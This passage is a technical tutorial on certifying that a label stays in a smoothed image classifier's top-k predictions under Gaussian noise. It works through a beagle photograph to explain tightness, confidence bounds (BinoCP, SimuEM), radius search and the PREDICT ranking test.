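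By the intermediate value theorem, some position in between gives exactly m. Removing that slab leaves the other τ − 1 labels a region with probability (τ − 1)m, and the argument repeats, one label at a time, until the last label takes what remains. Jia and colleagues write this as an induction and check that the two inequalities still hold for the later slabs, which have gaps where earlier labels already sit. They use the fact that, of two regions with equal probability before the attack, the one farther out along δ has the higher probability afterward.

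The k − τ stronger competitors occupy the next region inwards. The region's probability after the attack is T_k − T_τ, which is at least (k − τ)m, enough for each of these labels to have at least m. The strongest label's slab starts at the near end of the region. If its probability there is more than m, it stays; otherwise it slides outwards until its probability is exactly m. Either way, enough probability remains for the others. In the beagle example, τ is 2 and "basset" is the only label in this region.

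Sliding works because Gaussian noise is continuous. For attacks that change a few pixels, where the noise is discrete, the certificate of Jia, Wang and colleagues is only "almost tight".

### Two conditions on the bounds

In practice p_l is a lower bound and the competitors' probabilities are upper bounds, and these need not add up to 1. Theorem 2 therefore has two conditions:

- The target's lower bound plus the k largest upper bounds must be at most 1. Otherwise the target and the k competitors do not all fit into the space.
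- The target's lower bound plus all the competitors' upper bounds must be at least 1. Otherwise the labels cannot fill the space without some label exceeding its bound.

Estimated bounds can violate the condition on the k largest when the target and its strongest competitors take nearly all the votes, because k of the bounds are too high and only one is too low. If we know only that each competitor has at most 1 − p_l, the condition always fails for k ≥ 2. For "beagle" the sum would be 0.40 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.20. Jia and colleagues avoid such impossible totals by capping the bound on any group of competitors at 1 − p_l. The simple construction with k equal parts shows that the resulting radius is still tight in this case. In other cases where the bounds sum to more than 1, the radius is valid, but Theorem 2 does not rule out a larger one.

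The condition on the sum of all the bounds fails only if the target's lower bound is needlessly loose. Suppose that lower bound is 0.35 and the competitors' upper bounds add up to 0.62. Then the target's probability must be at least 0.38, so we can use 0.38 as the lower bound instead.

### A particular network may be far more robust

No larger radius holds for every base classifier with the given probabilities, but a particular classifier may be robust beyond it. For example, if a classifier ignores the picture and picks labels at random, "beagle" 40% of the time, "basset" 30%, and so on, no perturbation can push "beagle" out of its top three, but its certificate is still 0.521σ. At the other extreme, the slab classifier fails just beyond that distance. The worst case is less contrived when only the top label is certified. Cohen and colleagues show that for a two-label classifier with a single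 flat boundary, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) study the gap between the usual bound and the "perfect certificate", the lowest probability that the actual classifier gives the target within the allowed distance. They consider two labels and noise drawn uniformly from a ball. In one example, the competitor occupies a cone with its tip at the picture, and the gap grows as the cone narrows. In high dimensions, the usual bound can approach 0 while the true probability is close to 1. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so a modest shift moves most of the noise to places that the original noise never reached. The usual bound must count all of those places against the target. This extreme result does not carry over directly to Gaussian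 noise, because Gaussian noise reaches the whole space and its bound does not depend on the dimension.

They also tested real networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. If the usual certificate is exact at a picture, the target's probability must fall when the ball of noise gets slightly larger. For nearly half of the correctly classified pictures, the probability rose instead. The certificate probably understates robustness at those pictures, though this test does not measure by how much.

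### Adding the gradient

A further measurement can rule out the worst-case classifiers and so enlarge the radius. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) add the gradient of the label's probability, which gives the direction in which changing the picture raises the probability fastest, and how fast it rises. The gradient can be computed from the same noisy copies, because it is the average of ε/σ² over all copies, counting zero for those that f labels differently.

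A label with probability p has a gradient of length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and only a half-space reaches this maximum. A shorter gradient therefore proves that the label's region is not a half-space. For "beagle", with p = 0.40, the maximum is 0.386/σ. Suppose the actual gradient is half as long. The worst possible region is then a slab from about −1.15σ to 0.06σ, with competitors on both sides. Its probability falls to 0.25 at a distance of 0.62σ, whereas the half-space falls to 0.25 at 0.42σ. Since 0.25 is the threshold for k = 3, the radius from the target's probability alone would grow by almost half. (Mohapatra and colleagues treat only the winning label, with a threshold of one half, but the lower bound on the target's probability does not depend on the threshold.)

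The gains they measured for the winning label were much smaller. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient improved ℓ2 certificates only slightly, though it helped more against ℓ1 perturbations and attacks confined to one colour channel. They also found that the relative gain is largest when the label's probability is low. The gradient may therefore be more useful for top-k certificates, where the target often has less than half the votes, but their experiments do not test this.

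The number of samples needed is a serious obstacle. Estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies per picture on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore estimated only the gradient's length and a few similar quantities, which took 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, and they describe the method as a proof of concept. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient's length. In its illustration, the gains were again mostly marginal, but they were noticeable for a class with another class on several sides. This fits the slab example, since a region with competing classes on both sides has a short gradient.

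In principle this process can reach the true radius, because Gaussian smoothing makes each label's probability such a smooth function of the picture that its derivatives of all orders at one point determine it everywhere. Ettedgui and colleagues propose approaching the same limit by measuring the label's probability under several kinds of noise instead. The extra noise is used only for certification, so the predictions and their accuracy stay the same. With enough kinds of noise, the bound comes as close as desired to the perfect certificate, but in their general proof the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and they left a working implementation to future research.

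### Adding a limit on how fast the output changes

The half-space classifier switches abruptly at its boundary. Delattre and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the network's score for a label changes by at most L per unit of distance. The smoothing must then average the network's confidence scores (between 0 and 1) instead of counting votes, because a vote always jumps at a boundary. In the worst case, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L.

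In general, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The ramp lowers this limit and so enlarges the radius. With σ = 0.12 and L = 4, values that Delattre and colleagues use as an illustration, the limit falls from 8.3 to about 7.0 where the smoothed score is one half. The advantage disappears as σ grows or as the score approaches 1.

Certifying a radius this way requires a proven upper limit on L. The standard method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers, which can greatly overestimate L. For a ResNet-110, a common image network, trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the product is about 10 billion, while a search around individual pictures found a value of 19. With L = 10 billion, the ramp is practically a jump, and the radius is no larger than before. The search can miss the steepest place, so 19 is not a proven upper limit.

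Delattre and colleagues used such estimates in their experiments on CIFAR-10, and state that the resulting accuracies are approximations, not guarantees. The estimates brought certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack. Part of the remaining gap may come from the attack, which did not target the smoothed classifier directly and so probably made the network look somewhat more robust than it is. Prospects for real certificates are better with networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. For LiResNet, the one such network in their experiments, the search gave 4.8 and the provable product was 6.

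## Estimating the probabilities and the radius from noisy samples

So far we have treated the label probabilities of the beagle photograph as exact. In practice we estimate them by counting votes. Suppose we run the base classifier on n = 100,000 noisy copies, and it outputs "beagle" 40,000 times, "basset" 30,000 times, "foxhound" 15,000 times and "bloodhound" 10,000 times. The other 5,000 votes fall among the remaining 996 of the c = 1,000 labels, and none of these labels gets more than 1,000 votes. As before, k = 3, and we accept a probability of α = 0.001 that the certificate is wrong. Jia and colleagues use the same n, k and α as defaults in their experiments.

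### From probabilities to counts

The probability of "beagle" is the Gaussian probability of the region of picture space that the network labels "beagle". Picture space has 150,528 dimensions and the region's boundary depends on millions of network weights, so nobody can calculate this probability exactly.

The noisy copies are independent, and each gets exactly one label, with the same label probabilities for every copy. The counts therefore follow a multinomial distribution, like the results of rolling a loaded 1,000-sided die 100,000 times. Each count is binomial on its own, but the counts are dependent because they add up to n, so more votes for "beagle" leave fewer for the other labels.

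Putting the observed shares into the equation for the radius gives 0.521σ again, but without any guarantee. The share of "beagle" is higher than its true probability in about half of all samples, which can make the computed radius too large. We therefore need a lower bound on the target's probability and an upper bound on each competitor's. We don't need bounds in the other direction, because the true radius only grows if the target is more probable than we think or a competitor is less probable.

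All the bounds in the equation must also hold at the same time. If each of 1,000 bounds failed with probability 0.001, and the failures were independent, at least one would fail in about 63% of samples. We therefore need one-sided simultaneous confidence intervals, for which the probability that any bound fails is at most α.

### Goodman's intervals and those of Sison and Glaz

Statisticians have studied simultaneous intervals for multinomial probabilities since the 1960s, and Jia and colleagues considered two well-known methods before rejecting both.

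Leo Goodman's 1965 method approximates a statistic of the counts by a chi-squared variable. The approximation requires an expected count of at least 5 for every label. In the beagle example, 5,000 votes are divided among 996 labels, an average of about 5 each, so many labels fall short unless the votes are spread very evenly. Jia and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, where some labels have probabilities so close to zero that they get fewer than 5 votes even in a large sample.

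Sison and Glaz (1995) published a method that works better with small counts. May and Johnson (2000), in *Constructing two-sided simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions for small counts*, report that it performs well when the counts are spread fairly equally over many categories. But its confidence level is only approximately 1 − α, and may be slightly lower. This would hardly matter for most surveys, but a certificate is supposed to be a proof with a stated error rate, which it cannot be if the true rate might be somewhat higher.

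Sison-Glaz intervals also have the same width for every category, except where they run into 0 or 1, according to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library. This is a practical drawback because votes over noisy copies are usually very uneven. A label with no votes would get about as much allowance for error as "beagle", which is far more than it needs.

*Exact confidence coefficients of simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions* (2008) notes that the methods proposed since 1964 reach their stated confidence level only as the sample grows. It gives a procedure for calculating their true level at a fixed sample size, which had been unknown. In work on smoothing, Cullen and colleagues still cite Goodman's intervals for the bounds on the two most probable labels, where small counts are less often a problem.

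### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Jia and colleagues instead bound each label's probability separately, using Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. This method uses the exact binomial distribution rather than an approximation, so its error rate never exceeds the stated level, however small the count.

Suppose the target label gets n_l of the n votes. For any candidate value p of its true probability, we can calculate the chance of getting n_l or more votes. This chance grows with p, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which it equals α. With 40,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.3952. If the true probability of "beagle" were 0.3952, it would get 40,000 or more votes in only one sample in a thousand.

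The bound exceeds the true probability exactly when the count is so high that the probability of a count at least that high is below α. These counts form the upper tail of the distribution, and the whole tail has a probability below α, so the error rate is at most α.

Most software finds the bound with a Beta distribution. Scatter n points at random between 0 and 1. The number of points below p is binomial, with the same distribution as the votes for a label of probability p. At least n_l points lie below p exactly when the n_l-th smallest point does, and the position of that point has a Beta distribution with parameters n_l and n − n_l + 1. So the value of p we want is a quantile of this distribution. Write B(q; u, v) for the point below which a Beta variable with parameters u and v falls with probability q, and p_l⁻ for the lower bound on p_l. Then

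p_l⁻ = B(α; n_l, n − n_l + 1).

The upper bound on a competitor's probability, p_i⁺, is the value at which a count of n_i or fewer would have probability α. The same argument gives

p_i⁺ = B(1 − α; n_i + 1, n − n_i).

The upper bound also works for a label with no votes, where it simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n). This is about 0.00007 for 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

Clopper-Pearson bounds are often looser than they need to be. Voráček illustrates this with two samples and α = 0.05. The lower bound is then 0, 0.025 or 0.224 for a label that gets zero, one or two votes. If the true probability is 0.1, the bound fails only when the label gets both votes, which happens 1% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. If the true probability is above 0.224, the bound never fails. With n samples there are only n + 1 possible vote counts, and so only n + 1 possible bounds, so the failure rate cannot equal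 α at every true probability.

No deterministic method gives shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson, but Voráček obtains an error rate of exactly α by including a random number in the calculation. The resulting bound falls randomly between the Clopper-Pearson bounds for the observed count and the next higher count. The improvement is greatest for probabilities close to 1.

Approximate binomial intervals are simpler, but *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends exact ones because the approximations may overestimate the radius when the sample is small or a probability is extreme. *AdaptDel* (2025), a smoothing method that randomly deletes parts of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise, also applies Clopper-Pearson bounds to the top two labels.

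### BinoCP and SimuEM

Jia and colleagues offer two ways of turning the counts into a full set of bounds. BinoCP estimates only the target's probability and assumes that any competitor might have all the rest:

p_l⁻ = B(α; n_l, n − n_l + 1), and p_i⁺ = 1 − p_l⁻ for every competitor i.

There is only one estimate, so it can use all of α. If the lower bound on the target holds, all the upper bounds hold too. Cohen and colleagues used this estimate for the winning label.

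SimuEM bounds every label from its own count:

p_l⁻ = B(α/c; n_l, n − n_l + 1), and p_i⁺ = B(1 − α/c; n_i + 1, n − n_i) for every competitor i.

Each of the c bounds fails with probability at most α/c. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, c × α/c = α, however the failures are related. This is the Bonferroni correction. As Delattre and colleagues point out, it remains valid for dependent tests, which is essential here because the counts must add up to n. Dividing α equally among all 1,000 labels is always valid, although some labels may not need a share.

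In our example α/c is one in a million. This error probability is a thousand times smaller than the one BinoCP uses, but it widens the margin between the observed share and the lower bound by only about 50%. The standard error of the share of "beagle", which is the typical distance between the share and the true probability, is 0.0015. BinoCP places the lower bound 3.1 standard errors below the observed share, and SimuEM places it 4.8 below.

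| Label | Votes | Bound from BinoCP | Bound from SimuEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 40,000 | at least 0.3952 | at least 0.3926 |
| basset | 30,000 | at most 0.6048 | at most 0.3069 |
| foxhound | 15,000 | at most 0.6048 | at most 0.1554 |
| bloodhound | 10,000 | at most 0.6048 | at most 0.1046 |
| any label without votes | 0 | at most 0.6048 | at most 0.0001 |

BinoCP gives a slightly tighter bound on the target label's probability, but SimuEM gives far tighter bounds on the probabilities of competing labels, including useful bounds for labels that never appeared in the samples.

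The equation for the radius uses the k largest upper bounds, whichever labels they belong to. Every true probability is at most its bound, so the i-th largest true probability is at most the i-th largest bound, for each i from 1 to k. We therefore do not have to know which competitors are truly the strongest.

### Why the sum of upper bounds needs a cap

The equation requires an upper bound on the combined probability of S_t, the t weakest of the k strongest competitors. Adding the t individual upper bounds gives a valid bound, but the sum can exceed 1, where Φ⁻¹ is undefined. With BinoCP, the sums for t = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.60, 1.21 and 1.81.

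But the competitors together cannot have more than the target leaves over, so Jia and colleagues cap the sum at 1 − p_l⁻:

p_{S_t}⁺ = min( sum of the t upper bounds, 1 − p_l⁻ ).

The cap does not increase the error probability, because it holds whenever the lower bound on the target holds. In the beagle example, it replaces all three BinoCP sums with 0.6048. The SimuEM sums are 0.105, 0.260 and 0.567, all below the cap of 0.607, so the cap does not change them. It affects the SimuEM sums when the k strongest competitors have nearly all the remaining votes.

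### The radius for the beagle photograph

With these bounds in place of the exact probabilities, the equations for t = 1, 2 and 3 have the following solutions:

| t | Combined bound, SimuEM | Radius, SimuEM | Combined bound, BinoCP | Radius, BinoCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.492σ | 0.605 | none |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.497σ | 0.605 | 0.165σ |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.429σ | 0.605 | 0.409σ |

SimuEM certifies a radius of 0.497σ, or 0.248 at σ = 0.5, and BinoCP certifies 0.409σ, or 0.204. BinoCP's slightly better bound on the target label adds only 0.007σ here, much less than SimuEM gains from knowing that "foxhound" and "bloodhound" are unlikely.

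The bounds from SimuEM also satisfy both conditions of Theorem 2. The target's lower bound and the three largest upper bounds add up to 0.96, below 1, and adding the bounds on all the other labels brings the total above 1. So no proof could get a radius larger than 0.497σ from these bounds.

More samples give better bounds, though the returns diminish quickly. If the vote shares stay the same, the radii are:

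| Noisy copies | SimuEM | BinoCP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.445σ | 0.382σ |
| 100,000 | 0.497σ | 0.409σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.513σ | 0.417σ |
| exact probabilities | 0.521σ | 0.421σ |

With 100,000 noisy copies, SimuEM's certified radius is about 5% smaller than it would be if the probabilities were known exactly. Using ten times as many copies would recover two thirds of that loss. It would barely increase BinoCP's radius, which is limited here mainly because BinoCP doesn't use the competitors' counts.

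### When nearly all the votes agree

Jia and colleagues compared the two estimates on real images for k = 3. SimuEM did better at small radii and BinoCP did better at large ones. They explain that a large radius requires a high target probability, in which case 1 − p_l⁻ is already a good upper bound on each competitor's probability.

Suppose "beagle" gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on its probability is 0.9890 with BinoCP and 0.9884 with SimuEM. BinoCP certifies 2.96σ regardless of where the other 1,000 votes fall, but for SimuEM their distribution makes a difference:

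| The other 1,000 votes | BinoCP | SimuEM |
|---|---|---|
| split evenly among three labels | 2.96σ | 2.95σ |
| all for one label | 2.96σ | 3.15σ |
| five each for 200 labels | 2.96σ | 3.21σ |

BinoCP gives the larger radius only in the first case. There, the three competitors' upper bounds are about 0.0043 each, and their sum of 0.0128 exceeds the cap of 0.0116, so SimuEM has to use the cap, as BinoCP does. Both radii then come from the formula σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l⁻) − Φ⁻¹(1/4)), and BinoCP has the higher p_l⁻. In the other two cases, the third-strongest competitor has few votes or none. SimuEM can use this, while BinoCP must allow for three labels sharing the remainder equally. A high vote share for the target is therefore not enough to give BinoCP the larger radius when k is 3.

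The reversal is clearest when all 100,000 votes go to "beagle", where BinoCP certifies 4.49σ and SimuEM 4.31σ. SimuEM has no competitors with votes to distinguish, and its stricter error level now reduces the radius by more. The two lower bounds differ by only 0.00007, but Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1 that this changes the radius by 0.175σ. At 40% of the votes, a difference of 0.0026 changed it by only 0.007σ.

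A unanimous vote gives the largest radius that either method can return for this sample size. For σ = 0.5, that maximum is 2.16 for SimuEM and 2.24 for BinoCP, so only BinoCP can certify radii between the two. This limit comes from sampling and does not depend on the network. Even if the network labels every possible noisy copy "beagle", 100,000 votes are not enough to prove a probability higher than α^(1/n), or 0.99993.

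*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) describes the same compromise for certificates of a single winning label. The Bonferroni correction lowers the bound on the winner, so bounding the competitors separately sometimes gives a smaller radius. In most of the paper's experiments, the separate bounds still gave a larger one.

If we calculate both radii and keep the larger, the result could be wrong with a probability of nearly 2α, because each method may fail with probability α and the two may fail on different samples. To keep this probability at most α, we must either choose the method before looking at the counts or run each one at level α/2.

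### Searching for the radius

The radius still has to come out of the equation. For a given t, the certificate holds as long as the difference

g(r) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_l⁻) − r/σ ) − Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_{S_t}⁺) + r/σ ) / t

is positive. The solution has a closed formula for t = 1, and also when the cap applies, where it is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l⁻) − Φ⁻¹(1/(t + 1))). The cap always applies with BinoCP, which therefore needs no search at all. The remaining cases have no general closed solution.

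The function g falls steadily as r increases, from nearly 1 when r is very negative to nearly −1/t when r is very large. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, and we can tell from the sign of g at any point which side of the crossing that point is on.

Binary search uses this to close in on the solution. It starts with an interval whose lower end has a positive g and whose upper end has a negative one, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the crossing. For t = 2 and the bounds from SimuEM, g is 0.263 at r = 0 and −0.218 at r = σ. The first few steps are:

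| Midpoint tested | g at the midpoint | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | −0.002 | 0 to 0.5σ |
| 0.25σ | 0.127 | 0.25σ to 0.5σ |
| 0.375σ | 0.062 | 0.375σ to 0.5σ |
| 0.4375σ | 0.030 | 0.4375σ to 0.5σ |

The search stops when the interval is narrower than a tolerance μ. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.00001, which takes 16 halvings when σ = 0.5. No finite number of halvings is sure to hit the solution exactly, so the choice of which end to return matters. They return the lower end, where g is still at least zero. If R^t is the exact solution for t and r^t the returned value, then

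r^t ≤ R^t ≤ r^t + μ.

The numerical error can therefore only shorten the certified radius, by at most μ. A shortfall of 0.00001 is negligible next to a radius of 0.248. A smaller μ would reduce it further but require a few more halvings, which take almost no time compared with running the network.

The procedure solves for every t from 1 to k and keeps the largest r^t, since each one is a valid radius by itself. Unlike choosing between BinoCP and SimuEM, choosing the largest radius does not raise the error probability, because all k radii follow from the same set of bounds and are all correct if those bounds hold. The largest radius is also within μ of the exact R_l.

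### The complete procedure

Jia and colleagues call the whole algorithm CERTIFY. Its inputs are the base classifier f, the picture x, the target label l, and the values of k, σ, n, α and μ.

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every label.
2. Calculate p_l⁻ and the competitors' upper bounds with either BinoCP or SimuEM.
3. Take the k largest upper bounds. For each t from 1 to k, add up the t smallest of these and cap the sum at 1 − p_l⁻.
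4. For each t, find r^t by binary search.
5. Return the largest r^t if it is positive. Otherwise abstain.

Running the network in step 1 takes nearly all the computing time. Those runs do not depend on k, so certifying a label for the top ten takes essentially no longer than certifying it for the top one.

A label may be in the top-k set even when the procedure abstains, because its margin may be too small to establish with 100,000 votes.

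### What the guarantee covers

Proposition 2 of Jia and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, if CERTIFY returns a radius, then l is in the top-k set of the smoothed classifier at every picture closer to x than that radius. This follows from Theorem 1, because the bounds from step 2 all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

The probability is over the random draw of noisy copies, with the picture and the network held fixed. If the bounds hold, the certificate covers even perturbations that an attacker designs after seeing the certificate and the noisy copies used to compute it.

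The proposition guarantees that each run of CERTIFY issues a wrong certificate with probability at most 0.001. This does not mean that 99.9% of the certificates issued are correct. If a picture's target label is not in the top-k set, for example, every certificate issued for that picture is wrong. For a collection of 500 pictures, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5, regardless of how many pictures receive a radius.

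We must also fix the target label before we look at the votes. If we chose the label with the most favourable count and certified it from the same count, the bound would no longer have the stated error rate. Researchers who want to certify whichever label wins therefore draw two samples. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024), for example, identifies the winner and the runner-up from a first sample and calculates Clopper-Pearson bounds from a separate set of 100,000 copies. If the first sample does not clearly identify a runner-up, the paper bounds only the winner's probability, as Cohen and colleagues did.

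We also cannot repeat CERTIFY until it returns a radius we like, or add more samples after a disappointing result and recalculate the bounds at the same level. Each attempt adds another chance of error, and the first has already used the full error probability α. Voráček avoids this problem with confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every sample and guarantee that the intervals are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. We can then stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. In one test on CIFAR-10, deciding whether the winning label was certified at radius 0.5 took an average of 531 noisy copies, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that tried a few fixed sample sizes in turn.

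Proposition 2 concerns the ideal smoothed classifier, which ranks labels by their exact probabilities. A working system also has to estimate this ranking from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the three labels it reports might leave out "beagle" even when "beagle" is certified to be in the true top three.

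## Testing which k labels the smoothed classifier predicts

A system that reports three labels for the beagle photograph has to choose them from vote counts, and when two labels have similar probabilities, the less probable one can easily get more votes. Jia and colleagues handle this with a procedure called PREDICT, which either returns k labels or abstains. It is separate from CERTIFY and extends Cohen and colleagues' procedure for predicting the top label.

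### Certifying a label does not require the true order

CERTIFY can compute a radius for a given label without knowing the true order of its competitors, because it sorts them by their upper bounds. Suppose another photograph gets 40,000 votes for "beagle" and 30,000 for "basset", as before, but 12,600 for "foxhound" and 12,400 for "bloodhound". The last two counts are too close to show which label is more probable. The SimuEM upper bounds are 0.131 for "foxhound" and 0.129 for "bloodhound", and both are valid whichever label is more probable. Their sum is 0.260, the same as for the original photograph, so "beagle" again gets a radius of 0.497σ.

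Stating the whole top-three set is harder. It contains either "foxhound" or "bloodhound", so we need to know which of the two ranks higher, which we could ignore for the certificate.

### The steps of PREDICT

1. Count the votes over n noisy copies, as in CERTIFY.
2. Sort the labels by their counts, breaking ties at random, and keep the first k + 1.
3. For each t from 1 to k, compare the label in place t with the next one, using a two-sided binomial test. If the p-value is above α, abstain.
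4. If all k tests pass, return the first k labels.

The test uses only the votes for the two labels being compared. If the labels are equally probable, each of these votes is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

With 1,000 noisy copies of the original photograph and the same vote shares as before, the tests give:

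| Labels | Votes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| beagle, basset | 400 and 300 | 0.0002 |
| basset, foxhound | 300 and 150 | below 0.000001 |
| foxhound, bloodhound | 150 and 100 | 0.002 |

At α = 0.001, the last test fails, so PREDICT abstains. With 100,000 copies, all three tests pass easily, and PREDICT returns "beagle", "basset" and "foxhound".

Jia and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns the true top-k set. PREDICT runs up to k tests, each at level α. A Bonferroni correction would run each test at level α/k, but a theorem about rankings makes the correction unnecessary.

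### Why the tests need no correction

Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, introduce the problem with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214, Marco Rubio 151 and Carson 71, while Paul and Bush had 36 each. Comparing neighbours at a level of 0.05 verifies the first four places and stops at the tie for fifth. Hung and Fithian prove that the probability of declaring any place wrongly is at most 0.05 for the whole sequence of tests. (The p-value for Trump against Cruz was 0.006, so at α = 0.001 PREDICT would have abstained at the first comparison.)

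The proof has to account for the fact that the votes determine the direction of each test. We test whether "foxhound" is ahead of "bloodhound" only because "foxhound" got more votes. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) explains why a two-sided test allows for this. If the two labels are equally probable, the one-sided p-value for "foxhound" is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but we look at it only when "foxhound" leads, which is when the p-value is below one half. Among those cases, it falls below α/2 with probability α, so we have to double it, which gives the two-sided p-value.

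Each label must also be more probable than every label below it. "Beagle" is in first place only if it is more probable than all 999 other labels, so the p-value against each of them must be small. We only need to test it against "basset", the label with the next-highest count, because that test always gives the largest p-value.

This step needs a condition on the distribution of the counts. The theorem covers distributions in which the probability of a list of counts x has the form

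exp( θ·x − ψ(θ) ) g(x),

where θ contains one parameter per label, ψ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and g does not depend on the parameters. The function g must treat all labels alike and must be Schur-concave, which means that it never decreases when the counts become more even. For votes over noisy copies, the parameters are the logarithms of the label probabilities, and g(x) is the number of orders in which the votes could have arrived. More even counts allow more orders. Four votes for two labels can arrive in six orders if they split 2–2, in four if they split 3–1, and in only one if they split 4–0. Vote counts therefore meet the condition.

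Comparing a label with anything other than its nearest rival can be badly misleading. Hung and Fithian describe a study in which 20 schoolchildren chose, from seven options, the value they most hoped to embody as adults. Eight chose fame and five chose benevolence. The study tested whether fame had more than one seventh of the votes and reported a p-value of 0.006 for fame ranking first. Comparing fame with benevolence instead gives a p-value of 0.58.

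Running several tests does not raise the probability of an error above α, because in any sample a single test determines whether PREDICT makes one. Suppose the sample puts "beagle" and "basset" in their correct places but "foxhound" wrongly ahead of "bloodhound". The first two tests cannot cause an error, because those labels are in their correct places. PREDICT makes an error only if the third test passes, which has probability at most α. If k were larger, the later tests would run only after that error had occurred.

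Which test is decisive depends on the sample, because other noisy copies might have ordered the labels differently. Hung and Fithian therefore consider each possible order of the leading labels separately. Within one order, the decisive test has a fixed position and an error probability of at most α, so the average error probability over all orders is also at most α. Proposition 1 follows because PREDICT returns a wrong set only if it declares at least one wrong place.

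### A near tie for third place

For the photograph with 12,600 votes for "foxhound" and 12,400 for "bloodhound", the first two tests pass. The third has a p-value of 0.21, so PREDICT abstains. If the two labels were equally probable, about one sample in five would show a lead at least this large, so this lead gives the system little basis for choosing between the two possible sets.

CERTIFY also abstains if the target label is "foxhound", whose lower bound of 0.121 is below the upper bound for "bloodhound". "Beagle" keeps its certificate, so we know that it is in the top-three set and how far an attacker must move the picture before the label might drop out, even though we don't know the whole set.

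### A near tie for first place

Suppose the counts are 35,100 for "beagle", 34,900 for "basset", 15,000 for "foxhound" and 10,000 for "bloodhound", and no other label has more than 1,000. The first test has a p-value of 0.45, so PREDICT abstains without comparing third and fourth place.

The set is still clear, because each of the first three labels has at least 5,000 more votes than any label outside it. If we had named the target label in advance, CERTIFY would give a top-three radius of 0.427σ for "beagle" or 0.424σ for "basset".

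PREDICT abstains because it tests the order of the labels as well as the set, although Proposition 1 guarantees only the set. Testing the order helps when a system displays a ranked list, since any labels PREDICT returns are also in the right order at the same error level, but it causes unnecessary abstentions when a system needs only the set.

It is possible to test the top-k set alone. In *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) rank Australian political parties from survey responses. They test pairs of parties and limit the probability that any resulting claim is false. The tests rule a party out of the top k if they show that at least k others are more popular. With probability at least 1 − α, the remaining parties include the whole top-k set. The R package *csranks* (2024) computes confidence sets of this kind.

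The simplest version for 1,000 labels divides α equally among all 999,000 ordered pairs, so each test gets about one in a billion. A lead of 15,000 votes to 10,000 is still far more than enough. In the example, only "beagle", "basset" and "foxhound" remain. Since there are exactly three, they are the top-three set, and the order of "beagle" and "basset" makes no difference. For the photograph with the near tie for third place, four labels remain, which is more informative than an abstention.

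The disadvantage is that each test is stricter. When two labels together receive 25,000 votes, PREDICT requires a lead of about 520 votes, while this version requires about 950. It would therefore abstain on some pictures where PREDICT returns an answer.

### Exact ties

If the labels in places k and k + 1 have the same probability, there is no unique top-k set. Bazylik and colleagues define a category's rank as one plus the number of categories with a strictly higher probability. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 then have ranks 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4, so three categories are in the top two. Cohen and colleagues leave the smoothed classifier's prediction undefined when two labels tie for first place. During such a tie, PREDICT abstains with probability at least 1 − α, however many noisy copies it uses.

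Sood found two mistakes in the earlier theory, both involving ties. Hung and Fithian had suggested that, with c labels, the test for first place could use the slightly higher level cα/(c − 1). But if two labels tie for first place and all others are far behind, declaring either one strictly ahead is an error, and a test at level α already makes this error with probability α. PREDICT does not use the higher level, so this correction does not affect it.

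The other mistake concerns tied counts. Sood gives an example with three labels, each of which gets a count from four tosses of a fair coin. When all three counts are 2, the random draw puts a given label first one third of the time, rather than half the time as in a two-way tie. Clear leads therefore make up a larger share of that label's wins than the original proof assumed. As a result, among the samples in which the label comes first, the test can wrongly pass more often than α. Sood provides a corrected p-value. The effect on PREDICT should be tiny with 100,000 votes, because three-way ties for the lead are rare.

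### What more samples do

More noisy copies reduce abstention, but close pairs need a great many. If two labels have probabilities p and q, their expected difference in votes is n(p − q), while the random variation in that difference is about √(n(p + q)) when p and q are close. At α = 0.001 the difference must be about 3.29 times the variation, which requires roughly

n = 10.8 (p + q) / (p − q)².

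Halving the gap between two labels therefore quadruples the number of copies. If the true probabilities equal the vote shares in the examples, the hardest pair in each requires:

| Photograph | Hardest pair | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| original | foxhound 15%, bloodhound 10% | 1,100 |
| near tie for third place | foxhound 12.6%, bloodhound 12.4% | 680,000 |
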